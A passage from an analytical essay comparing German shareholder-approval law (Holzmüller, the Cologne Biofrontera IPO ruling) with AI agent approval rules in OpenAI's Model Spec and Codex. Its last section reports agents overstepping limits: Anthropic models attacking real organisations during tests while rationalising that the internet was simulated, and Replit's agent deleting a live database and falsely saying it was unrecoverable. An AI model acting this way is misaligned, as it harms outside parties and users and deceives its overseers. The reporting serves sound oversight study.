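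The third rule depends on what the particular buyer knew. A buyer who has seen accounts that list only the warehouse, and has received a letter from a shareholder objecting to the sale, can hardly claim to have trusted the managing director. A buyer who believed that Eiche owned several buildings keeps the warehouse. Cases between these two are difficult. If the buyer saw the accounts but heard nothing from the shareholders, for example, a court has to decide whether it was obvious or merely possible that the resolution was missing.

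Two scholars named Adolff have proposed a similar exception for the unwritten duty in stock corporations. Böffel supports it and applies it to purchases. The buyer could refuse to pay the price if it was obvious to the seller that the buyer's board should have asked its general meeting for approval. Böffel adds that abuse is easier to recognise in a very large deal. In Holzmüller, the Federal Court declined to apply the rules on abuse to the facts.

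The exception suits complete sales better than it suits the unwritten duty. A buyer may well realise that a company is selling everything. But someone selling a business to a stock corporation would have to know how large the deal is for the buyer, whether to measure its size by assets or profit, and whether the duty covers purchases at all. Courts have not settled the last two questions, so a breach would rarely be obvious.

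For complete sales, the exception also gives a buyer a reason to help enforce the duty. A buyer who suspects that Eiche is selling its only asset can ask for a copy of the shareholders' resolution before signing. If the managing director cannot produce one and the buyer signs anyway, the company may not have to hand over the warehouse.

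## The Cologne case, 2020 to today: a duty that can be enforced only quickly

A transaction remains valid even if the board breached the unwritten approval duty, so outsiders have little reason to check whether the board asked its shareholders. This leaves enforcement mainly to the shareholders, and the Cologne appeal court made it harder for them on 26 June 2025. The court dismissed a claim over the stock market listing of a US subsidiary that made about 80 per cent of its group's sales, because the parent's main shareholder had sued too late. It did not decide whether the board had needed a shareholder vote.

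### From a register entry to a listing

Schulz and Pikulska don't name the parties, but the details match Biofrontera AG, a Leverkusen company that sells skin medicines. Biofrontera's company announcement *Court Rules 2021 Executive Board and Supervisory Board Resolutions Concerning IPO* (2023) reports that the same lower court ruled on board resolutions from the same dates, 1 and 27 October 2021. The subsidiary was Biofrontera Inc., which sold the group's main product in the United States.

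In December 2020 the parent's management board, acting for the subsidiary's only shareholder, voted at the subsidiary's general meeting to create authorised capital, which is advance permission to issue new shares up to a fixed amount without another shareholder vote. The parent made no specific announcement, and the amended articles went into an electronic register. The subsidiary could then sell new shares to outsiders, for instance through an initial public offering, without any further step by the parent. The parent had no right of first refusal on those shares, because the law of the US state concerned does not provide one.

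A German stock corporation's shareholders are told before it creates authorised capital of its own. For example, Biofrontera's *Ergänzung der Tagesordnung der ordentlichen Hauptversammlung am 14. Dezember 2021* (2021) set out a proposal by a shareholder, Deutsche Balaton AG, to let the parent's board issue new shares with a nominal value of up to €15 million, about a quarter of the existing share capital. The notice included the full clause, which offered the new shares to existing shareholders first, and a report explained the one exception, for fractional amounts. The proposal needed a shareholder vote, and the law caps such an authorisation at half the share capital.

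In July 2021 the parent announced that it was seeking an IPO of the subsidiary, using the authorised capital. In September the main shareholder demanded a general meeting to vote on the plan, pointing out that the parent's stake could shrink considerably. The shareholder also applied for a special audit of the December 2020 step. The board did not comply, and the shareholder also failed in the local court.

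Both boards passed resolutions approving the IPO on 1 and 27 October, and the parent announced changes to the IPO's terms that month. In November the parent announced that the IPO had taken place. The subsidiary later issued more shares, some in a private sale to investors. On 14 December the main shareholder sued the parent for a declaration that the October resolutions were unlawful without the general meeting's approval.

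### Why the regional court found a breach

The Cologne regional court agreed with the shareholder on 9 December 2022. In the passages that Biofrontera quotes, the court found a "colossal loss of control" because the parent had let outside investors acquire a majority of the subsidiary. It said this inevitably caused significant losses for the parent and its shareholders. According to Schulz and Pikulska, the court followed the view in Holzmüller that a capital increase in a subsidiary can require a vote by the parent's shareholders.

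The facts fit the kind test well. After this IPO, outsiders held the majority in the subsidiary, whereas after a hive-down the parent's board still controls the business and the shareholders can at least put pressure on that board. The subsidiary issued new shares, so the investors' money went to the subsidiary, and the parent benefited only through the stake it kept. If the parent had sold a holding instead, it would have received the price. The subsidiary accounted for 80 per cent of sales, which is within the usual range for the size test, and Schulz and Pikulska call it by far the most profitable company in the group.

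A vote might well have changed the outcome. According to Biofrontera's *Informationsdokument gemäß Anhang IX der Verordnung (EU) 2017/1129*, two groups of shareholders held 39.98 and 29.54 per cent of the parent just before it issued new shares in 2024. If they held similar stakes in 2021, either group alone could have blocked a resolution that required a three-quarters majority.

According to the same document, the parent's stake in the US company fell from 26.4 per cent at the end of 2023 to 4.5 per cent a year later. The missing vote does not explain the whole decline, because the US company was short of money and kept issuing shares. By the end of April 2025 it was about €1 million behind on its payments to the German group. The parent also had to issue shares in 2024 to avert insolvency. Its former board could therefore argue that the US business needed outside investors anyway, but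 the shareholders never got to vote on that argument.

The stake later rose again. In 2025 the parent transferred its US assets, including patents and drug approvals, to the US company. In return, according to Biofrontera's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, the parent received shares equal to 10 per cent of the US company's equity and a claim to between 12 and 15 per cent of that company's US sales of the main product until 2043. The parent gets no share of those sales for any year in which they are below $5 million.

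### Why the appeal court did not decide whether there was a breach

The lawsuit attacked the October 2021 resolutions, but the appeal court treated the December 2020 authorisation as the real decision. Schulz and Pikulska report its reasoning, which has four steps:

1. By October 2021 the parent had done everything the IPO required of it. The subsidiary could carry out the rest alone, so the October resolutions merely confirmed what the parent had already made possible.
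2. The resolutions could therefore be unlawful only if the boards had a legal duty to prevent the IPO.
3. Such a duty might have existed if the December 2020 authorisation had itself needed a shareholder vote.
4. The shareholder had not challenged that authorisation in time. It had become final, and the court would no longer examine it.

The court held that the shareholder had forfeited the right to sue. Forfeiture (Verwirkung) means people lose a right if they leave it unused for so long that the other side may rely on their not using it. A shareholder must bring this kind of claim without undue delay, and the court used as a guide the one month that section 246(1) allows for challenging a general meeting resolution. In the court's view, the shareholder should have sued over the December 2020 step promptly after the IPO plan became public in July 2021, at the latest, and the demand for a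 general meeting in September was not enough.

The regional court had criticised the parent for giving up subscription rights when it approved the IPO, but the appeal court noted that the law of the US state provides no such rights.

The second and third steps are more doubtful. Until the IPO, the parent owned every share in the subsidiary, so the parent's board could presumably have withdrawn the authorisation or replaced the subsidiary's directors. A board that lets a transaction go ahead when it could still stop it is making a choice. In Holzmüller, the parent also had to obtain a vote before the capital increase itself, which suggests that an earlier authorisation does not remove the need for a vote.

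The appeal court gave the shareholder time after the July announcement, so its approach does not fully reward secrecy. But a shareholder who hears of a plan has only about a month to find out which earlier step made it possible and sue over that step, even if the board has yet to approve the plan itself.

### When the month should begin

Whether the lawsuit was late depends on the event from which a court counts:

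| Possible starting point | Date | Time until the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| The parent authorises new shares in the subsidiary | December 2020 | About a year |
| The parent announces the plan for an IPO | July 2021 | About five months |
| The boards pass their second resolution | 27 October 2021 | 48 days |
| The parent makes its November announcement about the IPO | 2 November 2021 | 42 days |
| The parent holds its annual general meeting | 14 December 2021 | None |

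The last starting point comes from a 2007 article by the legal scholar Schürnbrand on companies that issue authorised shares and exclude existing shareholders from buying them. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice had held that a board need not report to shareholders before it does this, so they may learn of the exclusion only after the new shares exist. Schürnbrand concluded that shareholders must at least be able to sue afterwards, and that the time limit should run from the general meeting at which the board reports on the share issue.

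Schulz and Pikulska ask whether similar reasoning should apply to a subsidiary. If so, and if the board reported on the IPO at the December meeting, the lawsuit was on time.

They also doubt that the conditions for forfeiture were met. Forfeiture requires that the board was entitled to trust that the shareholder would not sue. This is hard to accept when the shareholder had demanded a meeting and a special audit, and had gone to the local court after the board refused. Schulz and Pikulska add that the Federal Court has rejected forfeiture in similar cases.

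A broader criticism is that nobody can challenge a step the company never announced. This excuses the shareholder's inaction until July 2021 but is less convincing for the following months. The application for a special audit concerned the December 2020 step, so the shareholder knew something about it well before suing.

In the lawsuit, the shareholder claimed to have assumed that the boards approved the share issue only in October. The mistake would have been understandable, because the parent announced the boards' approval that month. A company that presents October as the month of the decision is in a poor position to argue that the time for objections ran out in August.

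The appeal court mainly answered that companies need finality. If old decisions never became final, a shareholder could keep attacking them indirectly whenever a later decision relied on them. This argument is strong when a shareholder wants to reverse a transaction, as in Holzmüller, where R could not get the port returned because he had waited too long. It is weaker against a claim for a declaration, which would not affect the investors' shares. Former board members benefit most from finality here, and the ten-year limit on the company's claims already protects them.

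### What a shareholder can still obtain

The available remedies depend mainly on how far the board has got:

| Stage | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the board acts | An injunction | The shareholder must know of the plan |
| After a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary | Reversal of the transfer | The shareholder must sue without undue delay |
| After outsiders have received new shares | A declaration that the board acted unlawfully | The shares remain valid |
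| After the company has suffered a loss | Damages from board members | The money goes to the company |

Of these, only an injunction preserves the shareholders' vote. The main shareholder of Biofrontera AG had between three and four months to seek one after the July announcement, and spent part of that time trying to obtain a general meeting. This was reasonable, since a meeting could have settled the dispute without a lawsuit about the board's powers. But the attempt did not stop the IPO, and the appeal court held that it did not preserve the right to sue either.

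The one-month guide is less strict than the rule it comes from. PwC Deutschland's *Aktuelles zum aktienrechtlichen Beschlussmängelrecht* (2026) reports a Munich judgment of April 2025 that claimants challenging a shareholder resolution must present the essential facts behind every objection within the month and cannot add objections later. Under the unwritten duty, a court can accept a later claim if there is a good reason for the delay, but this means that a shareholder who is still negotiating cannot know the last safe day to sue.

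A capital increase cannot be reversed once the company has carried it out and registered it, according to a Federal Court judgment of 10 October 2005 that Schulz and Pikulska cite. On another view, a defective increase is valid at first and can be reversed only with effect for the future. Even that would be difficult, because the company may have spent the money and the first investors may have sold their shares to people who knew nothing of the dispute. In Biofrontera's case, a US subsidiary had also issued the new shares, so a German judgment against its parent could hardly have cancelled them. The regional court's ruling did not affect the IPO.

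That leaves the declaration, whose main use is to prepare a claim for damages against board members. After the 2022 ruling, Biofrontera AG served formal notices on two former management board members and six former supervisory board members. In German procedure, such a notice is meant to stop the recipients from disputing the result again in a later lawsuit.

The company was defending the October resolutions in court, but if it lost, it might have been able to recover money from the people who had passed them. The appeal judgment has removed the finding that would have supported such claims. It is unclear whether a court hearing a damages claim would also have to treat the December 2020 step as final. In any case, the company would have to show what its stake would have been worth without the IPO, and without the IPO the US business might have run out of money.

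OLG München's *Keine Eintragungsfähigkeit einer Kapitalerhöhung aus genehmigtem Kapital bei rückwirkender Gewinnberechtigung und Bezugsrechtsausschluss* (2026) concerned a different kind of share issue. The new shares were to carry rights to profits from financial years that had already ended, and existing shareholders could not buy any. The court held that the issue could not be entered in the commercial register, and that a possible claim for damages did not protect existing shareholders well enough. A German capital increase takes effect only on registration, so a court can examine it before any harm occurs, even if no shareholder sues. The shareholders of Biofrontera AG had no such safeguard when a US subsidiary issued shares.

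### A breach that shareholders cannot see

If a decision is on the statutory list, the board has to call a meeting and publish an agenda, so shareholders learn of the decision before they vote on it. The month for a challenge begins with their resolution. A board that breaches the unwritten duty doesn't call a vote, so shareholders never get the notice that would have alerted them to object. The Cologne appeal court still took the one-month rule as its guide for these shareholders.

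To discover the December 2020 step themselves, shareholders would have had to check a foreign subsidiary's register entries and understand what its new articles allowed. The parent also published a prospectus for its own share issue on 3 February 2021, about two months after the authorisation. One shareholder has demanded almost €700,000 because the prospectus did not mention the later separation of the US company. When Biofrontera reported this in 2025, the claim had not reached a court. The omission may have been innocent if, in February, the board had no plan for an IPO.

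Schulz and Pikulska suggest that the board discuss such steps with shareholders at a general meeting when it authorises the new shares, or at least when it reports on their issue, so that both sides have a clear date from which to count. But a report after the shares exist comes too late for an injunction, and the parent held its 2021 annual meeting six weeks after the November announcement. A public announcement in December 2020 would have given shareholders about ten months to go to court before the IPO. It would also have helped the board, because a shareholder who had clear notice and did nothing would have had little excuse for suing a year later.

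### The appeal

The Cologne appeal court allowed a further appeal because the case is important for the development of the law. The shareholder has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice (II ZR 119/25), and the appeal was pending in December 2025.

If the Federal Court agrees that the shareholder sued too late, it does not have to decide whether the parent's shareholders should have voted on the IPO. If it disagrees, it must either decide that question itself or send the case back for the Cologne judges to decide. It would then also matter whether the vote was needed for the authorisation or for the IPO itself. Requiring a vote on the authorisation would protect shareholders earlier, but they may not hear of a breach until much later. They could more easily enforce a duty to hold a vote on the IPO, because a subsidiary's stock exchange listing is public.

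## Written rules that tell AI agents to ask about unlisted matters

German boards learned of the unwritten approval duty from court rulings on deals that other companies had already made, but AI developers can write such a duty down before an agent starts work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a document on how their models should behave and use it in training. Some of OpenAI's products also have their own approval rules.

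### Character or rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to the company's general-access models, but some specialised Claude models do not fully fit it. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude. The company uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" in the document because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the Model Spec's "rules of action" with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision, in October 2026, if anything widened the gap.

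Holzmüller also left a lot to judgment, so boards could not look up in advance whether they needed shareholder approval. A firm that deploys an AI agent has the same problem to the extent that the agent's character determines what it asks about. The firm can read a written rule in advance, but the rule helps only if its author described the right situations.

### OpenAI's rules for agents

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address". Agents also need some freedom in ordinary work. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its real-world effects.

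Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI (2025) had set out detailed rules for agents in the version of October 2025, where four provisions dealt with steps that the user might not have approved:

| Provision | What it covered | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scope | Any action outside the limits agreed with the user | Tell the user and seek approval |
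| High-risk activities | For example hacking, deception, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents and modifying itself | Refrain, unless an instruction explicitly authorised the activity |
| Doubtful instructions | An instruction that seemed mistaken, at odds with the user's aims or of unclear origin | Lean towards asking before any potentially costly action |
| Side effects | For example spending money, sending emails, deleting files and widening access to data | Keep them to a minimum, prefer reversible steps and avoid "significant unapproved risks" |

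The scope defined which sub-goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause. A product's design could set the scope, or the agent could propose one at the start, as a consulting firm does for a client. OpenAI wanted a record of each scope, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, so that software could check and enforce the scope.

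The table lists purchases, deletions and messages to outsiders only as examples of side effects, and they did not always need approval. An agent with an agreed travel budget could buy a ticket without asking again, because the user had already accepted that kind of spending.

Under OpenAI's rule, the scope lists what the agent may do and leaves everything else to the user, whereas the shareholders' closed list under German law leaves unlisted matters to the board unless the unwritten duty applies. OpenAI's rule therefore closes much of the gap that the Federal Court had to fill in 1982, provided that the scope is narrow. If a user agrees to a scope such as "run our IT", almost everything is inside it, and the agent could make fundamental decisions without asking.

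### An approval rule that software enforces

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its default mode, Codex may read files, edit those in a folder chosen beforehand and run local commands within that boundary. Any other action needs the user's authorisation first, unless the user has added an exception to the settings.

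Whether Codex needs approval depends on what an action accesses, so it does not have to judge whether the action is important. It needs approval for a harmless request to a website, but it can rewrite every file in the permitted folder without approval.

The two kinds of rule also differ in what happens after a breach. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec but acknowledged in the 2025 version that they did not yet fully do so. If a model sends an email without asking when it should have, the email is still sent. Similarly, a breach of the unwritten duty has internal effect, and the transaction remains valid toward outsiders. In Codex's default mode, the action does not happen until the user approves it. The closest German counterpart is the rule that a sale of all a company's assets is invalid without a shareholder vote.

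Blocking an action is easier to justify for an agent than for a company. When German law invalidates a contract, it may harm a buyer who trusted the board's signature, but no outsider has yet relied on a command that software holds back.

### What triggers the duty to ask

The kind test in German law concerns the loss of shareholders' rights. OpenAI's general clause on side effects was instead meant to prevent "bad surprises", which OpenAI defined as unexpected and lasting negative outcomes from actions the user might not have intended to permit.

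A hive-down is not necessarily a bad surprise in this sense, because the shareholders lose influence at once but any financial damage may not come until years later.

The agent in the first section moved its firm's customer database to an account that only the agent could open. The move saved the firm money and lost no data. The October 2025 version favoured steps that were "easily reversible by the assistant" over those that the user would have to act to reverse. The move meets this standard because the agent can move the database back at any time. But the firm cannot do so without the agent, just as the timber company's shareholders could not bring back the port without the board or a court.

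Other provisions fit the case better. Opening an account with a new provider probably went beyond any scope the firm had agreed to. It might also count as acquiring resources, which needed explicit authorisation. Of OpenAI's examples of side effects, the closest to mediatisation are wider access to systems or data and delegation to a sub-agent, because both can change who controls something without destroying it. But OpenAI listed them alongside ordinary spending and did not make loss of control a separate reason to ask.

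In default mode, Codex would probably have had to wait for approval before contacting the new provider. The firm might then have seen a request for network access and approved it without realising who would control the account. A rule that makes an agent ask at the right moment can still fail if the question leaves out what matters. When a company transfers all its assets, German law addresses this problem by requiring the company to publish the contract and the board to explain it at the shareholders' meeting.

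OpenAI's rules on passing work to sub-agents are stricter than German law on moving business to a subsidiary. The 2025 version required an agent that delegated work to make sure that its sub-agents, and their sub-agents, stayed within the same scope and obeyed later orders to stop. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version adds a warning against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. By contrast, the Federal Court in Holzmüller ordered a vote by the parent's shareholders only for capital increases in the subsidiary.

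The new version also tells the model to check when a request is within the user's instructions but the model expects that the user might not endorse it on reflection. This could help with the database, since the firm would hardly have wanted to lose access to its own data. But the agent has to notice the problem first, and it may miss it, just as a board that overestimates its own powers may.

An agent may also wrongly assume that its actions have no consequences. A root-level rule in the 2026 version requires the model to treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Under Holzmüller, a board could defend itself by showing that it had reasonably assumed it could act alone. OpenAI's rule bars the agent from relying on one such assumption, that its actions have no real effects.

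### How grave the matter must be

The unwritten duty to seek shareholder approval covers only measures on roughly the scale of the Holzmüller port, whereas an AI agent needs approval for any action outside its scope, however small. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules allowed no exception, even for an action that seemed to be in the user's best interest.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 for a business trip to London. If the user agrees, the agent may book a trip for $3,900 without asking again. A trip for $4,010 needs approval, even though it exceeds the budget by only $10. Like the €5 million threshold that a supervisory board might set for land sales, this limit is easy to apply but narrow. It does not help the agent decide whether to book a nonrefundable flight or one that arrives after the first meeting.

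For matters like these, OpenAI used words of degree. The agent had to avoid "significant" unapproved risks, ask before "potentially costly" actions in doubtful cases and keep each action "proportionate" to the task. It also had to take particular care to minimise irreversible side effects. The German size test has no direct counterpart to reversibility, which is a useful addition because the size of an action doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Even a small deletion, for example, can be permanent.

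But nobody can calculate what is "significant", and the examples do not always help. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the 2026 version because, in each, several reasons point to the same answer, so they teach little about difficult cases. Holzmüller had the same weakness because its only example was extreme.

A lower threshold for asking makes sense for agents in principle. The German courts had good reason to require shareholder approval of unlisted decisions only in rare cases, because a general meeting is slow and costly. A user can often answer an agent's question in seconds, though the time adds up over many questions.

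### Whether a broad instruction is enough

In Holzmüller, the shareholders' earlier vote for a broad clause in the articles did not count as consent to transferring the port. OpenAI's examples treat users' broad instructions in much the same way.

In the London example, the user asks the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. Read literally, this would let the agent start at once. In the answer that OpenAI approves of, the agent first sets out the flights, the hotel, the budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead. The user had already permitted a trip of some kind, and the agent's question lets them consent to particular terms, an opportunity the shareholders in 1972 did not get.

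Another example requires more consultation than Holzmüller. A user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the past six months. The request specifies the action, the type of email and the period, but OpenAI still wants the agent to show a list before unsubscribing and to suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them. A German board could carry out a measure this specific once shareholders had approved it, and would normally have to. The extra caution is reasonable because the user may not have realised that a mistake would be hard to undo, and asking takes little effort.

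General permission can be enough for smaller steps. If a programmer has switched on the option to apply code automatically and asks the agent to fix a particular bug, the agent may change the code directly. The permission is broad, but the task is narrow and the programmer can see the result in the editor. Similarly, the Federal Court distinguished founding an ordinary subsidiary, which a board can do under a general clause, from moving a company's core business.

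The 2026 version makes it easier to waive part of this protection. The rule on controlling side effects used to be root-level, so neither users nor the developers who build products on the model could override it. It is now user-level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

Under Gelatine, by contrast, a company's articles cannot lower the three-quarters majority. This rule prevents a majority from voting away the minority's protection. A person who uses an agent alone has no such conflict and can reasonably choose to be asked fewer questions. But when a company builds a product for others, OpenAI's hierarchy allows developers as well as users to override user-level rules, so a developer could remove a safeguard without the users' agreement.

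An agent might also skip a question because it is confident of the answer. The 2026 text forbids this. The model may help users think about what they want, but must not treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made. The Munich appeal court was more lenient in the Linde case, where it doubted that the board owed damages partly because shareholders would certainly have approved the deal.

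### Who must answer, and what silence means

Under the October 2025 version, only the original user or developer could approve a wider scope. Web pages, documents and the results of software tools had no authority of their own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to follow security instructions on a company's internal wiki. The page includes orders to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The agent must still ask the user for confirmation.

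However, an agent may be unable to tell who will receive its question. When a developer builds an application on OpenAI's models, the model cannot tell whether there is a separate user or how its messages relate to what that user sees, so a question meant for a person may go to a program. A German board, by contrast, knows that it must put its question to the general meeting, and a statute prescribes how to call one.

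Approval for a wider scope had to be explicit, so silence did not count as consent. Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, and when it ran out, the agent had to stop acting until someone confirmed a new scope. Within the scope, an agent that was still unsure what the user preferred could make reasonable assumptions, as long as the result would be acceptable under the plausible readings of the request.

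The timer reverses the effect of silence under the unwritten duty. Under German law, a principal who waits can lose the right to object, as Biofrontera's main shareholder did in the Cologne appeal court. Under OpenAI's rule, an agent that receives no answer loses its authority to continue. This is much safer for a principal who is busy or has not noticed a problem, but stopping can itself do harm, for instance halfway through moving a database. OpenAI partly addressed this by requiring an agent, before any irreversible step, to reduce the damage that a sudden shutdown could cause, for example by making a backup.

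The scope rule did not cover what an agent should do while it waits for an answer. Presumably it could continue work already within the scope. Codex sessions in manual approval mode stop to wait for the user, which Trębacz and colleagues say often makes long background sessions impossible.

OpenAI also wants users to be able to see what an agent has done. The 2025 version suggested that agents document irreversible actions and explain how to reverse them. According to Mowshowitz, a new section of the 2026 version requires the model to make its actions legible and to flag any evidence that oversight has failed. Biofrontera's shareholders had no such help when the parent authorised new shares in its US subsidiary without announcing the decision.

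### Asking too often

By 2025, OpenAI had warned that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could make users confirm everything out of habit, and had instructed the model to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". If a user approves every request without reading it, the agent is as free as it would be with no rule to ask, and the user may then seem responsible for the result.

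Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users frustrated by constant approval requests switch to Full Access mode, in which the software enforces no limits. An approval rule that is too broad can therefore leave users with less protection than a narrower one.

They illustrate the problem with 10,000 actions by agents working inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| The action stayed within the permitted boundary | 9,280 |
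| The action crossed the boundary and would have needed a user's approval in manual mode | 720 |
| A separate reviewing agent approved the action | 713 |
| The reviewing agent rejected it and the coding agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewing agent rejected it and the coding agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

If the reviewing agent judged every case correctly, a user in manual mode would have had to read about 102 harmless requests for each one that deserved a refusal. Few people would stay attentive for long. The figures do not show whether the reviewer was always right, and Trębacz and colleagues write only that it catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped.

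German boards also asked shareholders for approval too often after Holzmüller, and the Federal Court responded in Gelatine by limiting the duty to ask to rare cases. For users who choose automatic review, OpenAI kept the boundary in place but had another AI agent answer requests first. This is closer to letting the supervisory board consent in place of the general meeting, which German law does not allow for decisions that belong to shareholders. The substitution makes little difference to the user for a routine network request. For a step that changes who controls the user's data, however, one AI agent may approve what another has proposed, and the user may never hear of it.

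## Whether AI agents ask when something fundamental changes

A rule requiring an agent to ask helps only if the agent notices that the rule applies and stops. In four cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's models mostly did neither. Anthropic had told them they were working on an exercise without internet access, but they broke into real organisations' computer systems.

### Tests that reached the real internet

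Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also examined how the models had reasoned.

In each test, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. A configuration mistake gave the model internet access. The instructions did not specify which systems it could attack, or what it should do if the environment was not sealed.

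| Model | What happened during the task | How the model interpreted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with almost the same name as its invented target | The company was real but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the internet and published harmful software there | The internet was simulated | The session ran out of time |
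| An internal research model | The test environment shut down its target | The internet was a replica | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Other organisations' machines were part of the exercise | The model used up its computing allowance |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to the board in Holzmüller. In its written reasoning, it correctly described the company as real but assumed that it was allowed to go ahead because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. When Anthropic re-ran key moments, the model questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5 per cent of the time.

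Yet Opus 4.7 could answer the question when asked. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75 per cent of samples. Asked next who had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not. The Federal Court asked whether a board could reasonably assume that it could decide alone. Opus 4.7 had no good reason to assume that, but it hardly ever considered the point.

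Mythos 5 had more warning signs and explained them away. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would not be acceptable, then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly stated this in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

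Anthropic also replayed the run, pausing it to ask the model about possible harm. Sometimes the model answered that there was a small chance of real damage. When Anthropic asked why the model was continuing, it retracted that answer in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 2 per cent or less when Anthropic challenged it.

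OpenAI requires models to treat their side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise. This rule might not have helped here, because Anthropic's prompt had told the models otherwise.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it considered the models' reasoning biased and their behaviour reckless, and it regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring by then, because when Anthropic re-ran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

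### Nobody to ask

The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, and no person took part. The incidents therefore show more clearly that the models failed to stop than that they failed to ask.

When its target became unreachable, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, but a bug in Anthropic's software kept the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the same run it broke into another organisation's machine.

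To test how much permission to stop would have mattered, Anthropic re-ran the research model's transcript with an added instruction that let it end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When the re-run started at the point where the target went down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it started later, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of runs.

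A German board in doubt can always call a general meeting. These models had no equivalent way to ask, so a duty to ask would have been of little use.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs, and the four incidents involved seven runs. These figures don't give a failure rate, because a model can only fail in this way if it can reach a real system. Such failures were much more frequent in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

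In all these tests, the model was told to attack something and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app for business contacts with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. On 18 July he wrote on X that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" and had then deleted the live database. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, which quotes his posts.

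Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, as SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports.

It is less clear whether Lemkin had mentioned the data. A ban on changing code does not literally cover deleting records, but Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking the agent why it had acted during a "code and action freeze", which would also cover a deletion. The incident is therefore better evidence of agents breaking express instructions than of agents overlooking unlisted matters. Either way, the agent should have shown Lemkin the planned deletion before carrying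 it out.

Afterwards the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". It also claimed that nobody could recover the data, but Replit did, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to hide the loss.

The agent's statement that it "panicked" is weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic found that its own models' answers changed with the wording of the question, and the agent may only have been giving an angry user a plausible reply. Its false claim about recovery is more serious, because Lemkin might have given up on data that still existed. His posts include screenshots, but they describe one user's experience with a 2025 product, so they don't show how often such things happen.

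### What made the models stop

Experiments can show what might have changed the outcome. Anthropic took the Opus 4.7 transcript, edited what the model saw, and counted how often it still acted against the real company:

| What Anthropic added | Share of runs in which the model still acted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69 per cent |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67 per cent |
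| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23 per cent, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note to the model that prohibited access | 0 per cent |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already accepted that. An express prohibition stopped it completely. The model followed a stated limit but did not infer that a stranger's system was off limits, which is the same gap that a closed list leaves.

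Even an explicit limit became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with an inserted reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55 per cent after one more turn of its own work, and in 40 per cent after three turns. The original run had more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction given once at the start might have had little effect by the end.

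The replays exaggerate the problem to some extent, because the transcripts already contained harmful behaviour that the model may have continued. Anthropic therefore also built simulated tests that started from scratch. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted scope. In another, the model could not finish an ordinary programming job without going outside its workspace.

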